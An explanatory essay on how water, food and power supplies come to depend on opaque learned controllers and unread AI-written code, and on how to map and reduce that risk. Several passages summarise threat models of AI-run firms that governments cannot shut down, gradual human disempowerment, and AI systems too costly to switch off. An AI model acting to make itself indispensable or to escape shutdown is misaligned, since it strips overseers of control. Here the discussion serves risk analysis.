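# Dependence of essential goods on black-box systems: how to judge and reduce the risk

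## What it means to depend on a system nobody understands

Water, food, electricity and medicines reach people partly through systems that nobody fully understands, such as controllers that computers tuned from data, software that AI models wrote, and factory processes whose designers retired years ago. People rely on these systems because most of them work well most of the time. An imaginary waterworks serves 500,000 people with 100,000 cubic metres of water a day (about 200 litres each) and stores 75,000 cubic metres of treated water, enough for 18 hours. It uses a learned controller to set its chemical dosing and pumping, meaning that a computer derived the controller's settings from years of plant records and no engineer wrote them as rules. One night the controller fails. The staff restart it, but it fails again, and the engineers who installed it cannot explain why.

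How bad a controller failure is depends mostly on things outside the controller. Full tanks last 18 hours at normal use. If the operators can run the dosing and the pumps by hand within 12 hours, the town keeps its water. If they need 48 hours, the taps are dry for 30. The missing explanation matters because people can't promise a repair time without knowing the cause.

An essential good is a good or service whose absence for days or weeks endangers life or public order, such as water, food, electricity or critical medicines. The controller of a water supply is a black-box system if people can observe its behaviour but do not understand its inner workings well enough to predict, repair or rebuild it. The supply's dependence on the controller is how far the supply falls when the controller becomes unavailable and nothing can replace it in time.

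Heavy dependence on a black box is worrying, but dependence and opacity don't always occur together. A waterworks may depend completely on a large pump that any good mechanic understands, and hardly at all on a program that nobody understands, such as one that forecasts next week's demand.

### Who holds the missing knowledge

A system can be clear to one person and opaque to another who lacks the training to examine it, a point that Wood and Rebera (2026) take from the researcher Jenna Burrell in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They also distinguish systems that people could understand in principle but cannot in practice from systems that no one is in a position to understand at all. It helps someone responsible for a supply to ask who, if anyone, has the missing knowledge.

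The maker of proprietary software knows how it works, but a utility that buys pump-control software often gets a program it can run without being able to read its code. Contracts and law can remedy this through a right to inspect the code, or through escrow, where a third party keeps a copy and hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt. In *Intellectual Debt*, the Harvard legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain suggests exploring escrow for hidden data sets and algorithms once public use of them passes a certain level.

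Sometimes people once understood a system, but that knowledge has been lost. Banks still process trillions of dollars with programs in COBOL, a decades-old language that most universities no longer teach, and Zittrain reports that replacing such systems has cost banks hundreds of millions of dollars. The remedy is to find the retired staff, work out what the code does and write it down, or to start again. The reasons behind a design are harder to recover than the design itself. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team whose project stalled by week eight because nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey warns that such reasons can be impossible to recover if nobody records them at the time.

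Nobody has ever known how a large neural network (a program that a computer fits to examples) reaches its results, so a contract or interview cannot secure an explanation. Research may supply part of one, and Zittrain notes that some machine-learning methods already provide partial explanations of their results, though they are sometimes less accurate. Until research gets further, the supply's operator can limit what the network controls and keep a backup that can do its work.

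A single product can combine all of these. The hypothetical waterworks' controller might be a neural network whose training data the supplier keeps secret, fed by sensors that a long-departed engineer chose for reasons nobody recorded. Escrow would give the waterworks the network and the data, but its staff still would not know why the controller sets the doses it does.

### Why developers cannot read their own network

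A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Suppose the controller in the invented waterworks takes in 40 sensor readings. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every reading by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results go to the next layer, which does the same. With two layers of 256 units and two outputs, chemical dose and pump speed, this small network has about 76,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

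A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's output with the desired output on a recorded example, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over a great many examples. The developers wrote the training program and can print out every weight, but no line in the printout will read "when the river turns muddy, add more coagulant". The network's equivalent of that rule is spread across thousands of weights, most of which also affect other responses.

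Not knowing how a network works has practical consequences even when the network is very accurate. Zittrain gives the example of Inception, Google's image-recognition network. Its builders know how they built it but not how it gets a particular image right. MIT students changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to people, and Google's system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. An engineer who knew which features the network used could have guessed where it would fail, but without that knowledge people find the failures one at a time.

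### Code that no person has read

A competent programmer with enough time can follow AI-written code line by line, which nobody can do with a table of weights. But if no person has read the code, nobody understands it yet, and there is no human author to ask.

AI now generates a lot of code. At Google, it generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026.

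So it matters what "reviewed" means. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time about 90% of code changes were labelled "AI-authored". The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews with a human-written comment fell from about 39% of changes to 21%, while approvals without comment held at around half. Yet developers did not undo changes more often. That is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a count of undone changes misses many defects and is little evidence of whether anyone could explain the code when it broke.

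Human review has also thinned in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that by mid-2026, human comments per line had dropped to 36% of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on changes with no detectable AI use.

Other data point to a slower shift. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume by 30%, but not software releases* summarises a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies, in which AI agents accounted for only 10.8% of proposed changes and 23.3% of review comments as of March 2026. Part of the difference probably comes from how changes are counted, since a person can submit a change that an AI mostly wrote. He and colleagues also picked a company that was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit its use, so their numbers are closer to an upper limit than an average.

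Surveys suggest that many people review AI-generated code without fully understanding it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. About 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Inc. Russia reports that 82% in the same poll said staff still check most or all AI code by hand, but 58% grasp only its general intent. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the poll, so the exact percentages deserve limited weight. The same applies to a testing company's survey, covered in TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, in which 81% of teams admitted merging AI code they did not fully understand.

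There is some experimental evidence that people understand code they wrote themselves better than code they produced with AI. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one small piece of Java code themselves and produce another with an AI chat tool, then look for errors that the experimenters had planted in both. People found 11% more of the errors in their own code and finished 20% faster. The gap was modest, but participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood markedly less. The tasks were also tiny. In a system of a million lines, the gap could be much wider, or it could matter less because no one ever understood all of the code anyway.

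None of these sources measures how much unread code runs pumping stations or drug factories, so a waterworks would have to ask its own suppliers. It could also use a test that Bodkin and colleagues designed for AI laboratories. For each important aspect of a piece of work, at least one of the people responsible should be able to explain, without AI help, what it does, why they built it that way and how it fails. The test suits unread code, because a team that fails can go and read the code, but it does not suit the inside of a neural network, which Bodkin and colleagues explicitly exempt.

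Many teams put off reading the code that AI writes for them. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who knowingly accept working code before they can explain it and later hand the bugs back to the AI. This keeps the software running, but anyone who depends on the software now also depends on an AI system to repair it.

### Answers first, explanations later

Zittrain (2019) uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use answers that work before they know why they work. The practice is much older than computing. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and an explanation of how it works followed in 1995. The package insert for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Zittrain does not think this is always a mistake, and says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown.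 He objects that society keeps no record of where it relies on unexplained answers, and that machine learning lets it rely on vastly more of them.

Zittrain also argues that the intellectual debts of separate systems interact. In 2011 two sellers on Amazon were pricing the same book about flies by formula. One set its price at 99.83% of its rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each full round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, doubling them roughly every three rounds, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. Both formulas were easy to understand, but the problem came from their interaction, which nobody was monitoring. Zittrain expects thousands of interacting learned systems to be far less predictable.

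Testing cannot easily keep up with interactions, because the number of possible combinations grows so fast. Ten drugs can be combined in 45 pairs, or in 1,013 ways if larger combinations are included. In the invented waterworks, suppose the controller has learned to pump when electricity is cheap, while the power company's learned system sets prices partly from the waterworks' past demand. Each system could pass every test its owner runs and still push the other into conditions found in neither system's training records. The larger claim that such interactions make civilisation more fragile needs separate evidence.

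A system can become too complex for any one person to understand even without machine learning. In *Overcomplicated* (2016), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman argues that many technologies have reached this point because people keep adding to them, connecting them to other systems and writing in exceptions for rare cases. He advises engineers to study such systems somewhat as a naturalist studies wildlife, by collecting odd behaviours and accepting partial understanding.

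Storey would probably answer that one person's understanding was never the right standard. She writes that no single developer ever needed to understand a whole system, as long as the team shared enough understanding to change it safely. That seems right, and it means fewer systems count as black boxes than Arbesman's picture might suggest. Suppose the six engineers at a waterworks can together predict how its controller will behave, repair it and rebuild it. The controller is not a black box, even if none of them could do all this alone, but it may become one after two of them retire.

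### Stopped, wrong or withdrawn

The simplest failure is when a system stops working. Everyone knows at once, and in the invented waterworks the 18 hours begin. In 2012, a routine software patch went wrong at the Royal Bank of Scotland. Millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments, and the problem lasted for days. After a system stops, the time needed to repair or replace it matters most, and understanding the system shortens that time. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI's Hidden Unpayable Intellectual Debt* makes this point about CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update disabled 8.5 million devices in 2024. Its engineers knew how their software worked and quickly caught the mistake, though getting all the machines running again took longer. If a neural network fails, its engineers may find no faulty line of code to correct.

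A system can also fail silently, running and answering on time while its outputs are wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could push the aircraft's nose down in response to false sensor readings, and two aircraft crashed. In the invented waterworks, a controller that adds too little disinfectant might not trigger any alarm, and noticing the error is itself a hard problem. The storage tanks protect the town when the controller stops, but in this case they fill with badly treated water. After 18 hours at the normal rate, the plant has produced a full tank's worth. Someone then has to switch off a controller that appears to be working and throw away the reserve.

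Finally, a supplier or a government can withdraw a system that still works. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its security software in the United States and, from late September, from updating copies already in use there. A supplier might also go bankrupt, drop a product or shut down the online service that a controller needs. Repair skills don't help, because nothing has broken. The loss may be permanent, and it can affect all of a supplier's customers at once, so a neighbouring waterworks that might have lent a spare controller may need one too. But withdrawal often comes with notice. Kaspersky's customers had about three months, which might be enough time to install a different controller if someone at the plant still knows what the old one was for.

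## Judging whether the danger reaches the whole of society

When the controller at the hypothetical waterworks fails, 500,000 people may lose their water, but the rest of the country can still send tankers, bottled water and engineers. Towns and firms quite often lose systems they depend on, and those losses rarely become catastrophes, largely because others can help. Several writers argue that this protection is weakening because the helpers increasingly depend on the same systems or on equally fragile ones. Their arguments differ, and some are much better than others.

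### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim proposes that if technological development goes on indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is close to certain. He attributes this to the way technology develops in general rather than to any particular invention. New technologies depend on older ones, so every supply comes to need more things working at once. Competition pushes firms towards efficiency, which usually means fewer spares and closer connections. People also scrap the old equipment, and the old techniques disappear when the workers who knew them leave.

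Manheim illustrates this with farming. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and a farmer who lost a horse could often borrow one because the neighbours' horses rarely died at the same time. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and programs on remote servers. Manheim suggests that if the servers went down, a dairy farmer might not know what was in stock and might be unable to feed the cows. That seems a little exaggerated, since the farmer could check the feed store in person. Irrigation that only works through a remote server is a better example. If the server failed, every farm using it would lose its irrigation at the same time.

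Firms spend less on reliability than society would want, because a firm can't lose more than everything it has, however much damage its failure does to others. Manheim argues that moderate spending on safety may also make the eventual failure worse. The spending prevents small breakdowns, so engineers keep building on a system for years without learning where it is weak. When the system fails, society may be four or five steps past the last version it could have gone back to.

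Manheim argues that this kind of fragility leads to collapse only under three conditions. There must be no simpler system that can take over. Failures must be rare enough that the system grows too complex for anyone to maintain or replace. Failures must also either spread from one system to the next or hit many systems at once through a shared weak point.

He also names three assumptions and says that the hypothesis falls if any one of them is false:

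- New technology keeps trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as farming, communications or transport.
- Economic growth keeps absorbing people's effort, so that society never has so much to spare that it can easily afford robustness everywhere.
- Weaknesses stay hard to find, so that at least some failures come as a surprise.

The assumption about efficiency is easy to satisfy, because it has to hold in only one sector. But closer connections may not make a sector more fragile. Deaths from famine have fallen enormously since the early 1960s, while farming has become far more complicated and more dependent on trade. A region whose harvest fails can now buy grain from elsewhere. Manheim notes that spreading computing over many machines can make it both more efficient and more robust, though he thinks most new technology makes systems more fragile. He supports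 that broader claim with examples rather than a count.

The assumption about resources probably holds, because rich countries could pay for a great many backups today but mostly choose to spend the money on other things. On hidden weaknesses, Manheim points to mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified, which might one day make failures much easier to rule out. Neural networks make this harder, since people mostly find their failures one at a time.

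The word "indefinitely" also matters a great deal, because even a constant 0.1% yearly chance of collapse would add up to 63% over a thousand years and eventually approach certainty, with no growth in fragility. Someone planning a water supply needs to know whether the yearly chance is rising and how fast, and Manheim gives no estimate. A long quiet period doesn't settle this, because he would expect one shortly before a very large failure. People can learn more by testing whether the older method still works.

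Manheim wrote partly in answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Bostrom worries about a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, for example because it lets a few people easily kill millions. Manheim replies that enough beneficial and mixed technologies might together destroy a civilisation too.

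The two dangers need different remedies. Bostrom discusses much stronger policing and global governance to stop the few people who would use a black ball. Policing does little to reduce fragility, because everyone involved may be a decent engineer trying to cut costs. Manheim still sees a use for global governance, but he mainly wants more investment in technologies that make systems resilient and more attention to how each new technology could fail. A single waterworks can follow some of that advice without global coordination.

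### Accidents that nobody could foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a narrower conclusion from accidents that had already happened. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, as he used the term, parts interact in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see, which stops operators from working out what is going wrong. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that they have no time to find out and step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are common.

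His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

On Perrow's account, the 18 hours of storage at the invented waterworks allow the staff time to work through any confusion before the water runs out. Power grid operators have far less time, because supply and demand must balance from second to second.

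Other researchers thought Perrow was too gloomy. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, which ran complex, tightly coupled operations for years with remarkably few disasters. The group credited constant training, overlapping checks, a habit of reporting mistakes, and a willingness to let whoever was closest to a problem act on it, so that even a junior sailor could halt flight operations on a carrier.

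Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents and concluded that Perrow's view explained them better. But none of the weapons ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so an optimist can read the same history as evidence that the safeguards worked.

The Berkeley research offers only limited reassurance about black-box systems, because carrier crews repeatedly practised the same manoeuvres with equipment that engineers understood thoroughly. Staff who don't know why a controller sets a particular dose will find it harder to notice a bad one. They can still report anything odd, rehearse a shutdown and let the night shift order one.

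Perrow's claim is the best supported of these arguments, but it concerns single plants, ships and networks. Society as a whole is in danger only if many of them fail together or cause each other to fail, and he needs a further argument for that.

### Cheap goods from firms nobody can steer

The danger discussed so far is that systems stop, but the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch worries that they might keep going. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a fictional "production web", in which software firms sell a tool that makes management decisions, and companies that use it outcompete those that don't. Soon, mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities are trading mainly with each other. Their real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters trained for productivity.

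Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to object. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts see no harm to consumers when prices keep falling. In one version of the story, people ask their governments to shut down the web of companies, but the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for survival. The governments don't act, and the companies eventually use up the farmland and drinking water that people need. Critch's main point is that no single company has to cause this. If one refuses to automate, another takes its place, because competition rewards automation.

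A critic in the discussion under the post raised a good objection, that entities which care only about growth would win very slowly against people who also spend money on living well. If most of the economy saves 99% of its income and one group saves 95%, the critic estimates that the group loses about half of its share of the world by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The loss is closer to a third if wealth grows in proportion to saving. The group would still be thousands of times richer than before, and keeping people fed and safe would cost a tiny part of that wealth. Taxes already move much larger amounts from high savers to low savers.

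Critch answered that small advantages can escape regulators' notice and still add up, and that countries would copy a rival's ruthless firms to avoid falling behind. The critic asked why those firms would cooperate with each other better than their host countries would, and never got an example that settled the question. But the critic made one large exception for AI systems that turn out not to do what their owners want, in which case things could go wrong much faster.

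The critic seems to have the stronger argument about the timing of human extinction. The objection is much weaker against the middle of the story, where people come to depend on firms they can't inspect. That dependence requires only cheap goods and ordinary competition, and a simple breakdown could cause a shortage long before anyone has outcompeted humanity.

### When supplying people stops paying

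*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to do the work. For example, farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mostly because they do useful work themselves. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, by default much less of that income reaches ordinary people, and producers have less reason to care what those people need.

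In the extreme case, people struggle to get necessities in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Producers move to more profitable customers and stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, so some necessities become expensive and then unavailable. Spare parts and repair crews don't help, because nothing has broken.

The obvious reply is that governments can tax AI profits and give people money to spend. The calculations from the debate over Critch's story suggest that food and water would cost a small part of a much larger economy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well for a long time from redistribution or from owning capital. But they worry that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments, and that a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to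 them. The disagreement is therefore about whether voters keep the power to tax. That depends a lot on the country, and the paper gives no probability or date for losing it.

One part of the argument applies much sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in a skill once they think machines will take it over, even if the machines can't do the job yet. A waterworks could run short of trainee operators because young people have heard that the job has no future. It would then depend more on its automated controller, even though the controller hadn't improved.

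### Systems that cost too much to switch off

In their failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people can often stop a dangerous system by turning it off, but explain how dependence can prevent this. An organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to turn a system off, yet not dare to do so because it has no workable alternative.

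Made-up costs for the invented waterworks show how much a delay in switching to hand dosing can matter. Suppose the staff suspect that the controller is adding too little disinfectant. If they are right, leaving the fault alone would do $50 million of harm. If they can start dosing by hand before the tanks run out, switching the controller off costs perhaps $100,000 in overtime, which is worthwhile if the chance that they are right is above 0.2% ($100,000 divided by $50 million). But if hand dosing takes 48 hours to set up, the taps will be dry for 30 hours. At $20 per person per day, this costs $12.5 million, so switching off is worthwhile only if the chance is above 25%.

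A manager without a fallback can therefore be acting sensibly when they ignore a 10% chance that the water is unsafe, which allows a silent failure to persist. Sienicki and Sienicki note that independent fallbacks, retained human skill and rehearsed handovers all make interruptions less harmful, so this situation isn't inevitable.

They are also stricter about evidence than most writers on this subject. They require separate support for the claims that AI could cause a serious disruption, that the disruption would spread, and that society couldn't recover. By that standard, the argument about switching off is solid for a single plant but a reasonable guess for a whole economy.

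### People have always relied on things they did not understand

An old and rather powerful objection is that if reliance on unexplained things were so dangerous, it should have ruined us already. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and researchers still argue about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. No one understands a whole market economy. In South America, people learned to make bitter cassava safe by grating, soaking and heating it, long before anyone knew that it releases cyanide.

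An experiment shows how people can improve things without understanding them. For *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues asked volunteers to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving a weight on each of its four spokes. Each person had five tries, then passed their last two designs and the speeds to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got considerably faster along the chain, but people at the end were no better than those at the start at predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

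In other chains, people could also write down a theory for their successor. This didn't help much. Many of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two physical effects involved, and people who inherited a partial theory tended to explore only the effect it covered.

Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades without being sure why it works, and have harmed patients with treatments that came with a convincing explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London concludes from such cases that where causal knowledge is shaky, it makes more sense to demand careful tests of accuracy than explanations, and to use a system only for the purpose for which it was tested.

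London and Derex and colleagues are right that a black box can be reliable and that an explanation can be worse than useless. But they mostly ask whether something works, and someone in charge of a supply also has to ask what happens when it stops. People can sometimes rebuild a thing they can't explain. Chemists can make lithium tablets without knowing what lithium does in the brain, and if a factory burns down, another one can follow the recipe. A cassava cook could also follow a recipe without knowing why it worked.

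A neural network fits this pattern only partly. Anyone with the file can copy the network exactly, which is easier than building a drug factory, but the copy has the same faults. If the file is lost or faulty, engineers have to train a new network, which may behave differently in ways nobody has tested.

A common reply to the objection is that the knowledge markets rely on is spread among many people, whereas nobody has the missing knowledge about neural networks. This is a good answer to the comparison with markets. If a pencil maker loses its graphite supplier, somebody at another mine knows how to dig graphite. The reply doesn't answer the comparison with ether or cassava, because for a long time nobody could explain those either, and people still managed to use them.

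How people adopted these things is a more useful guide. Cassava processing developed over many generations, and a village that got it wrong mostly poisoned only its own people, so other villages could learn from the mistake. In the wheel experiment, each try took moments, the result was a plain number and a slow wheel hurt nobody. Trial and error works under those conditions, but it works badly when the harm is delayed or everyone tries the same thing at once. Drug companies sold thalidomide in dozens of countries from 1957, partly for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe damage before its withdrawal in the early 1960s. The United States then began requiring proof that new drugs work, and other countries tightened their rules too, which is partly why people are now comfortable with drugs whose workings are unexplained.

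Maize shows what can go wrong when people move an unexplained practice to a new place. Cooks in Mesoamerica boiled maize with lime, which releases the vitamin niacin. Maize later became a staple in parts of Europe and the American South, but cooks there didn't use lime. Poor people who ate little else developed pellagra, a disease that can kill. Nobody knew what the lime was for, so nobody had a reason to insist on it. An engineer who simplifies a drug factory's inherited process could also remove an essential step without knowing what it does.

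Some safeguards are still possible when adoption is fast. Software can record every decision it makes, and engineers can test a controller on years of old data before it runs a pump. A company can also update one plant at a time and wait between updates. These steps recover some of what slow tradition provided, and they mainly require patience. The objection therefore succeeds against the idea that people should never rely on what they can't explain, but it is much weaker against the worry about installing the same unexplained controller everywhere in the same year.

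### What 272 experts said about overreliance

Expert surveys can give different pictures of how serious this danger is, depending on the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 kinds of harm between 2025 and 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th when the experts picked their top three concerns, but 20th of 24 for expected severity.

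Part of the gap may arise because everyone could pick any risk as a top concern, but experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may also worry about things a severity scale doesn't capture well.

A more basic problem is that the study's definition of "overreliance" covers users who trust AI too much, become emotionally or materially dependent on it, or follow its advice in a medical emergency. It doesn't really cover a city that can't treat its water without a particular program. Parts of that danger appear under other headings, such as multi-agent risks, which include cascading failures. One expert, explaining a worry about loss of human agency, wrote that we may depend on networks of AI agents so critically that we cannot "just turn it off". This is close to the argument about switching off, but it is one person's comment.

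The sectors are too broad as well. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, groups utilities with shops, warehouses and transport, so waterworks have no separate rating. It groups farming with mining, construction and manufacturing, and that group rated fairly low across all the risks, partly because it uses less AI so far. Health care got a high rating for vulnerability to overreliance.

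Even with public and private efforts to reduce the risks, the panel gave each of the 24 more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. These numbers deserve caution because the experts had no record of accurate forecasts, some had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The ratings are decent evidence of what worries people who study AI risk but very little evidence of how often an essential supply will fail, so a low rank for overreliance shouldn't reassure a water company.

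### When a local failure becomes a social one

A failure endangers the whole of society, rather than one town or firm, when it happens in many places at once, no older method is left to take over, and recovery takes longer than the stocks last. If any of these conditions is missing, the failure may still be expensive and frightening, but people get through it.

Failures that happen together are more dangerous because the affected places can't rely on outside help. If the invented waterworks lost its supply completely, the town would need 7,500 cubic metres of water a day at 15 litres per person, a common minimum in humanitarian emergencies. That is 250 loads from tankers that hold 30 cubic metres each, which a country could probably manage. If 20 towns of the same size used the same controller and a bad update stopped them all, they would need 5,000 loads a day, and there may not be enough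 tankers.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe two ways the danger can reach the whole of society. Several services may share a weakness, or trouble in one may cause trouble in the next. Variety protects against a shared weakness, while stocks and the ability to disconnect protect against spreading. Shared weaknesses are easy to miss. Manheim describes carmakers that had tried to reduce the risks in their supply of parts. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the tsunami had shut down.

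A country can withstand even a very widespread failure if an older method still works. If operators at all 20 waterworks can set the doses by hand, the staff at each have a tiring week, but the country avoids an emergency. This depends on having the valves, the manuals and people with the right skills, which may fade after years of watching a screen. Manheim's examples suggest that the equipment can be lost before the skills, as when old software no longer runs on new machines and the factories that made the old machines have closed.

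Recovery also gets slower when many places fail together, because they compete for the same experts. Suppose the controller's supplier has four repair teams and each plant takes two days to repair. If one plant fails, it is running again in two days, but if 20 fail, the last takes ten. The waterworks holds 18 hours of water, which wouldn't last through even the two-day repair. Grain stores often last for months, which gives people time to improvise, while a power grid has almost nothing in reserve.

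All of this can also happen with systems that people fully understand. Twenty waterworks with identical, perfectly understood pumps could fail together if the pumps shared a bad bearing. Opacity hides the shared fault beforehand and lengthens the repair afterwards, and it may also hide the failure itself until the stored water is bad too.

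## Tracing what an essential good depends on

The carmakers in Manheim's example didn't learn that their paint suppliers shared a pigment factory until a tsunami shut it down. A waterworks can find many of its own hidden dependences on paper, before a failure exposes them, by working backwards from the tap. This is harder than starting from a list of the computer systems it owns, but such a list leaves out everything the waterworks relies on and doesn't own.

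### Working backwards from the tap

Begin with the smallest supply that would be acceptable. Suppose the managers of the invented waterworks settle on 50 litres of safe water per person per day, a quarter of normal use, or 25,000 cubic metres for the whole town. This choice changes the rest of the analysis a lot. The full tanks last 18 hours at normal use but three days at the minimum. If hand dosing takes 48 hours to set up, the town can still get through, provided people cut their use within about eight hours of the failure. (Leaking pipes would shorten this, since leaks don't respond to appeals.)

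The next step is to list everything needed to deliver that minimum, including decisions, which people tend to forget. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of large US utilities, gives some everyday examples, such as which pumps to run, how high to fill a tank, and how much alum to add to make dirt clump together and settle. A person or a system also decides when to reorder chemicals and whether the water is fit to send out.

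Then mark the entries that rest on a black box, and write down how long the minimum supply could continue without each one and what could replace it. Part of the invented waterworks' map might look like this:

| What the supply needs | Black box? | Time before supply suffers | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical doses | Yes, the learned controller | 18 hours, or up to 72 with rationing | Hand dosing, ready in 12 to 48 hours |
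| Electricity for the pumps | Partly, through the power company's forecasts | Minutes | Diesel generator with two days' fuel |
| Disinfectant | No, but a learned program orders it | 10 days | Second supplier, one week |
| River sensors | No | Under an hour, if the controller needs them | Hand samples |
| Licence check on the controller supplier's server | Unknown | 24 hours, then the controller stops | None |

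Dependencies like the licence check turn up only when someone asks what the controller needs to keep running. Each row also needs a second look for failures that would go unnoticed.

The last step is to trace each entry back to its suppliers, and then to theirs. The tracing could go on indefinitely, so it needs a stopping rule. A reasonable one is to stop at anything that has several truly separate sources, or that people could replace well before its loss affected water at the tap. If nobody can find out what an entry depends on, it is useful to record "unknown" so that the next person knows whom to ask.

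### Dependence passes along the chain

The computer-security specialist Dan Geer argues in *A Rubicon* that dependence is transitive, and therefore so is risk. If a waterworks depends on a chemical factory and the factory depends on a software company, the waterworks depends on the software company, even if nobody there has heard of it. If several of the waterworks' suppliers use the same software company, they may all fail in the same week. Geer worries most about unacknowledged shared risk of this kind. He adds that older manual methods mostly fail independently, while software mostly doesn't, so replacing manual methods with software links supplies that used to be independent.

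Geer is right about where to look, but we can't tell from the word "transitive" how much of the risk gets through. A power company could lose its billing software for a month without any interruption to the electricity supply. If the chemical factory stops for three days, a waterworks with ten days of disinfectant can keep treating water as usual. Stocks also add up along a simple chain. If the distributor holds another five days' worth, the factory can stop for about 15 days before the waterworks runs short.

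Links that carry information or instructions usually have little or no buffer. A water utility can't stockpile future dosing decisions, for example, so a distant failure often reaches the tap fastest through software. A map should therefore show how quickly a failure would pass along each link, as well as which way the dependence runs.

### A method built for banks

British financial regulators require banks to identify their important services and to set a limit on the disruption each could tolerate. In *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, extends this approach to AI. He argues that most AI rules focus on whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented. A bank could meet all of these standards and still rely on an outside model it cannot replace.

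In his framework, a bank first lists the AI components behind each important service, including any inside products it has bought. It rates each one for criticality, meaning how badly the service would suffer without it, and for substitutability, which has three grades. A component is substitutable if the bank can move to another model or provider with acceptable time and effort. It is degradable if the bank can fall back on something more limited, such as manual work or fixed rules, before the disruption becomes intolerable. It is irreducible if no workable fallback exists. The two ratings give four tiers:

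- Tier 1 is high criticality and irreducible. The board should know about the component, and the bank should plan for losing it and try to create a substitute.
- Tier 2 is high criticality but degradable or substitutable. The bank should rehearse the fallback.
- Tier 3 is low criticality and irreducible. The main danger is that someone starts using the component for something important.
- Tier 4 is low criticality and substitutable, and needs only ordinary monitoring.

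Shelby's list has no place for a component of low criticality with only a limited fallback, but light treatment seems right for that too.

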